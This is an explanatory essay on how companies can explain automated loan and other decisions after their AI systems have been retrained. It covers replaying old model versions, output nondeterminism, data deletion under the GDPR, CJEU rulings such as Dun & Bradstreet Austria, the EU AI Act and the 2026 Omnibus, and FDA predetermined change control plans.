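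Conversation is useful mainly because people can ask questions in ordinary language. The objection to it concerns where the answers come from, but an assistant can get an answer by running a test. If the officer asks, "Would you have approved him without my note?", the assistant could rerun the case ten times without the note and reply, "I approved him in only two of ten runs." She should be able to open the ten runs herself, since the assistant's summary of them could also be wrong. Blandfort and Pawar similarly suggest that a system able to look up its own behavioural record could describe itself accurately without introspection.

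## Explaining past advice after the system has changed

In March, a woman applies for a loan. The bank's AI system gives her a score of 57, and the bank refuses her. In September she asks the bank for its reasons. The bank has retrained the system six times since March and hasn't kept the old version. The officer enters her old application form into the current system, which looks up her debts again and returns the same score, 57. Compared with an average score of 60, her debts lower her score by 2 points, having started her job recently lowers it by 9, and her income raises it by 8. The officer writes to her that the bank turned her down because she had changed jobs.

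The March version subtracted 12 points for debts, added 9 for income and gave no weight to job tenure. Its debt figure was wrong because the credit register still listed a loan that the applicant had repaid in January. With the correct figure, she would have lost only 2 points for debts, scored 67 and got the loan. The officer's letter describes the current system accurately but gives the wrong reasons for the decision, and it hides a mistake that the applicant could have contested. Because both versions give the same score, nobody has any reason to doubt the letter.

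### Past reasons and present reasons

An explanation of the past decision describes how the version that gave the advice used the information it had at the time. An account of what the current version would recommend can help someone who plans to reapply, but it explains the old decision only if nothing relevant has changed. A reconstruction infers the old version's reasons from surviving records, such as training data or other scores from the same month. It may well be right, but the applicant should know that it is an inference.

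A general assistant makes these easy to confuse, because a new model will usually explain its predecessor's advice as if it were its own.

The simplest protection is to save the explanation along with the decision. Regulation B, which implements the US law against discrimination in lending, already requires something similar. A lender that rejects a consumer must state its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them, and must keep records of the application for 25 months.

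A saved explanation covers only what the software was set up to explain at the time, and if the method was unfaithful, the saved explanation is wrong. The March attribution would have pointed the officer to the debts. To find out whether the repaid loan had decided the outcome, she would have to rerun the March version of the system with that loan removed.

### What a replay needs

Running a stored earlier version on a stored input is called replay. It takes more than a copy of the model:

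| Ingredient | What happens without it | Whether companies tend to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A different model answers | Usually, if they run the model themselves |
| Settings | The threshold or the instructions may differ | Usually, unless staff edit them without keeping a history |
| Memory | The assistant reads notes it saved later | Less often, because new notes can replace old ones |
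| Retrieved documents | The model reads the current lending policy | The documents often, the exact passages less often |
| Tool outputs | The credit register returns September's figures | Only if the system logs them |
| Random seed | The software makes different random choices | Sometimes for their own models, rarely for a supplier's |
| Input | There is nothing to run | Usually, until the retention period ends |

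The last column is a rough guide to engineering practice, since no survey seems to have counted what companies keep.

During a replay, the software has to feed the model the stored tool outputs instead of calling the tools again. The officer's attempt in September failed partly because the system made a new request to the credit register. Relying on stored outputs also limits which questions she can answer with a replay. If she wants to know whether a guarantor would have helped, the assistant may try to look up the guarantor's debts, and the March records contain no output for that request.

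The storage needed to keep old versions depends on the kind of model. Twelve monthly copies of a 50-megabyte credit model take up only 600 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so daily copies would add up to about 51 terabytes a year. If tuning adjusts only a small set of added weights, storing just what each update changed can take much less space.

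### Why the same input can give different answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A company can prevent this by always taking the most likely word, or it can save the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. The answers can still differ because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order in which a model's hardware adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is processing.

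In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to the same model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next word. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the output, all 1,000 responses matched, but the software ran more slowly.

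A company can therefore replay a case exactly if it controls the software and prepares in advance. Otherwise, it can replay the case many times and report how often the assistant gives the same advice. If the old assistant advises rejection in 93 of 100 runs, rejection was its usual advice, but the runs may give different reasons, and the bank can't tell which reason resembles the original one.

The bank should also check that a replay reproduces more than the final score, because the September system returned 57 too. If the bank had saved March's attribution or the debt figure from the register, the officer would have noticed the difference immediately.

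### Models that a supplier runs

Many businesses use a language model over the internet without holding its weights. They can save what they sent and what came back, but they can't rerun a query after the supplier retires the model. Some suppliers sell access to dated versions that stay fixed until retirement, which helps with a complaint made after six months but perhaps not one made after three years. OpenAI has offered customers a seed setting and a code identifying the configuration behind each answer, but warned that identical results weren't guaranteed.

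In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes replay possible in principle, but customers can't run a retired model themselves. A bank that expects to need replays could use a model with downloadable weights, or negotiate access to old versions in its contract.

If the March weights are gone but the training data survive, the bank can try to rebuild that version by training ten models on the March data with different seeds and running the application, with the register's old figure, through all of them. If all ten reject her and nine subtract the most points for debts, debts were probably the reason. If four approve her, the bank can't say with any confidence why the original rejected her. Even if all ten agree, they could all be wrong, because any mistake the bank makes about the old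 training procedure would affect every one of them.

### When deletion removes the evidence

Rebuilding also requires that the data have not been deleted. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right to erasure. If the woman asks the bank in June to delete her file, the bank may have nothing to replay in September. A company may keep data that it needs for legal claims, and a person who needs the data for her own claim can ask the company to store them without otherwise using them. To make that request, the woman would have to know in June that she might want an explanation later.

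The bank also can't retrain the March version exactly if former borrowers have had their records deleted. Keeping the old weights might avoid this, but the European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Keeping a model that still contains traces of a customer's deleted records may therefore raise the same objection as keeping her file.

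Researchers have studied a neighbouring conflict, in which deletion invalidates advice that people are still following. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) measures it in two ways. One is how much the model's output for the advised application changes after the deletion. The other is how far the advice itself would have to move:

Φₚ(ω) = ‖x̌₁ − x̌_ω‖ₚ

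Here x̌₁ is the application that the original model recommends, x̌_ω is the one that a model trained on the remaining data would recommend, and *p* sets the distance measure. If the original advice was to lower a debt ratio to 40%, and the model trained without the deleted customers requires 37%, the distance is three percentage points. In the paper's experiments, removing as few as two training examples could invalidate up to 95% of the advice from popular methods. The software had searched for the most damaging examples, so ordinary deletion requests should usually invalidate much less advice.

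*Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation* (2023) proposes ROCERF, a method for computing counterfactuals that stay valid after such deletions. It uses an approximation to keep the calculation practical. The method could keep the next applicant's advice valid, but it can't recover the reasons for a decision whose records are gone.

In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about deleted records under the law that preceded the GDPR. The city of Rotterdam had told a resident, Mr Rijkeboer, which parties had received his data during the past year, but it had deleted the older records. The court held that people's right of access extends to the past. It found that keeping records of recipients for only one year, while keeping the data itself much longer, was not a fair balance unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. The case was about who had received data,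 so it only suggests how the court might treat the reasons for a loan decision.

A bank could compromise by keeping a small record of each decision (the version number, the main inputs and the attribution) and deleting the rest of the file. This would have been enough to reveal the repaid loan. But the bank couldn't fully replay the decision from this record, which would still contain personal data.

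### A customer refused a €10 phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A loan officer's involvement therefore doesn't necessarily exempt the score.

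The most important ruling on what a company has to explain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer ("CK" in the judgment) a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the operator had received the opposite assessment.

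The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the reported result differed from the one the operator used, the firm had to explain the difference.

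The judgment doesn't discuss updates, but if the bank explains an old decision by running the application through its current version, it isn't describing the procedure "actually applied." The counterfactual also has to come from the old version. September's system might have approved the woman with two more years in her job, but in March she needed only a correct entry in the register.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to list scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated by the same rule, so that she could check what it told her. A system retrained monthly would have only about a month of scores calculated by the same rule. The CJEU didn't make such a list a general requirement. If information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company has to show it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

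An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm owed CK an explanation, and the European ruling came in February 2025. A system retrained monthly would have gone through about 64 versions in between. The judgment sets no minimum period for keeping old versions, so a company could owe an explanation it can no longer produce.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act's definition of AI in Article 3, which SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions* reproduces, mentions adaptiveness only as something a system may have. The duties that bear on past advice are in later articles and apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In the text of the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the main provisions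 are these:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 13 | The provider's instructions must help deployers interpret outputs and collect logs, and must describe changes planned in advance |
| 15 | If a system keeps learning, the provider must prevent or reduce feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs |
| 43 | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning, changes specified in the original assessment don't count |
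| 86 | The deployer must explain certain decisions to the people they affect |

Logging under Article 12 is meant for tracing risks and monitoring the system, and the logs don't have to be detailed enough to replay each decision. Other articles require logs to be kept for at least six months, subject to other laws, and banks keep them under the rules for financial services. If a woman asks in September about a decision made in March, her request comes close to the end of the general minimum period. Providers have to keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of relevant changes, but that description isn't enough to rerun her application.

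The duty on feedback loops could help when a lender wrongly rejects people, since applicants who never get a loan can't prove the lender wrong by repaying it. But the duty concerns how providers build a system, and it doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to be told that such a loop affected her score.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption questioned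 how much this right adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. An explanation of the wrong version of a system would not meet the standard set out by the European consumer organisation BEUC, whose *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12, 13 and 15 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 43 and 86 are outside the postponed parts of the Act, so they formally apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to explanation in a separate chapter on monitoring and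 enforcement. But the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk was also postponed, so it's doubtful that an applicant could use Article 86 before December 2027.

A further exemption covers high-risk systems that providers put on the market before the new date. The Act will generally apply to operators of these systems only once the design changes significantly. A bank could argue that monthly retraining doesn't change the design, even after it has changed many applicants' scores. The Omnibus sets no threshold for when gradual learning becomes a significant change.

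The Omnibus also makes deletion a legal requirement in one case. It lets more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, and mentions feedback loops as a particular reason. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If such a correction raised someone's score, the bank could still show her its record of why it needed the data, but not the data that justified the correction.

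The EU's AI Office can order a company to keep documents and explain its general assistant if the assistant's developer also made the underlying model. Certain systems provided by financial institutions are exempt. Regulators can use this power to investigate, but an applicant can't use it to demand a replay.

### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices get approval for future changes in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) describes how a manufacturer submits a plan for these changes along with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again each time.

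Under the FDA's 2024 edition, a plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The third, an impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks. The manufacturer also has to show which part of the protocol applies to each planned change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

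Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of skin lesions. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new cameras, as long as the software still detects at least 90% of cancers in a fixed test. The company couldn't release a version under the plan if it detected only 88%. If the software began to recommend treatments, its purpose would change, so the company would probably have to apply again.

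Users learn that a device may change mainly from its labelling. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), the labelling should say that the device uses machine learning, has an authorised change plan and may change with updates. The FDA's guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, although the underlying statute lets the agency require labelling for safe use as a device changes. A doctor who reads such a label knows that the device may have changed since it examined a particular patient, but still needs a version number to find out which software it was using then.

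The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also published guidance on change plans, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs)*, a September 2026 blog post by the insurer Medmarc. Article 43 of the AI Act uses a similar idea, but credit scoring gets less outside scrutiny because the provider normally carries out the assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan.

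### Explaining decisions or limiting changes

A duty to explain each decision protects the person affected by that decision. It could have uncovered the repaid loan, which no test of average accuracy would have found. It also works for changes that nobody foresaw. But it helps only people who ask, and usually only after they have been harmed. To explain a past decision, the company also needs the old version of the system or a good record of what that version did, and the law may not clearly require the company to keep either.

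Approval in advance can stop a bad update before it reaches anyone, including people who would never ask for an explanation. Experts can examine the test procedure once, and a company can then improve its system without applying again every month. This suits medical devices, where patients can rarely judge an explanation of an image network.

But an update can stay within the approved range and still make things worse for someone, since even a more accurate version can make new mistakes. If the skin software gave a patient a warning in March and none in June for the same photograph, she would want to know why, and she couldn't find out from the plan.

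A strict range can show what the system recommended in the past. Suppose the bank's plan prevents any update from moving an applicant's score by more than 1 point, and the officer enters the same information the system had in March. If the score is 57 after six updates, the March score must have been between 51 and 63, so the old system recommended rejection. With a limit of 3 points per update, the March score could have been anywhere from 39 to 75, and the officer couldn't confirm the recommendation. She couldn't learn the reasons for the recommendation from either limit.

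An approved plan also covers only the changes described in it. A plan for an assistant could include limits for memory and tools, but it would require testing many more combinations than a plan for retraining alone.

### How far companies comply

There is little evidence about compliance. The Dun & Bradstreet case shows that a company can give someone an account that conflicts with the actual assessment, and that correcting it can take years, but one dispute gives little indication of how common this is. The AI Act's main duties for credit scoring don't apply yet.

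A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues of a different transparency law gives some reason for caution. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits and notify applicants. The researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Employers had considerable freedom to decide whether the law covered their tools, so a missing audit didn't prove a violation.

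No comparable study seems to have checked whether companies explain old decisions correctly after an update. Researchers could request explanations for decisions made before a known update, but they would need the companies' records of the earlier versions to check them.
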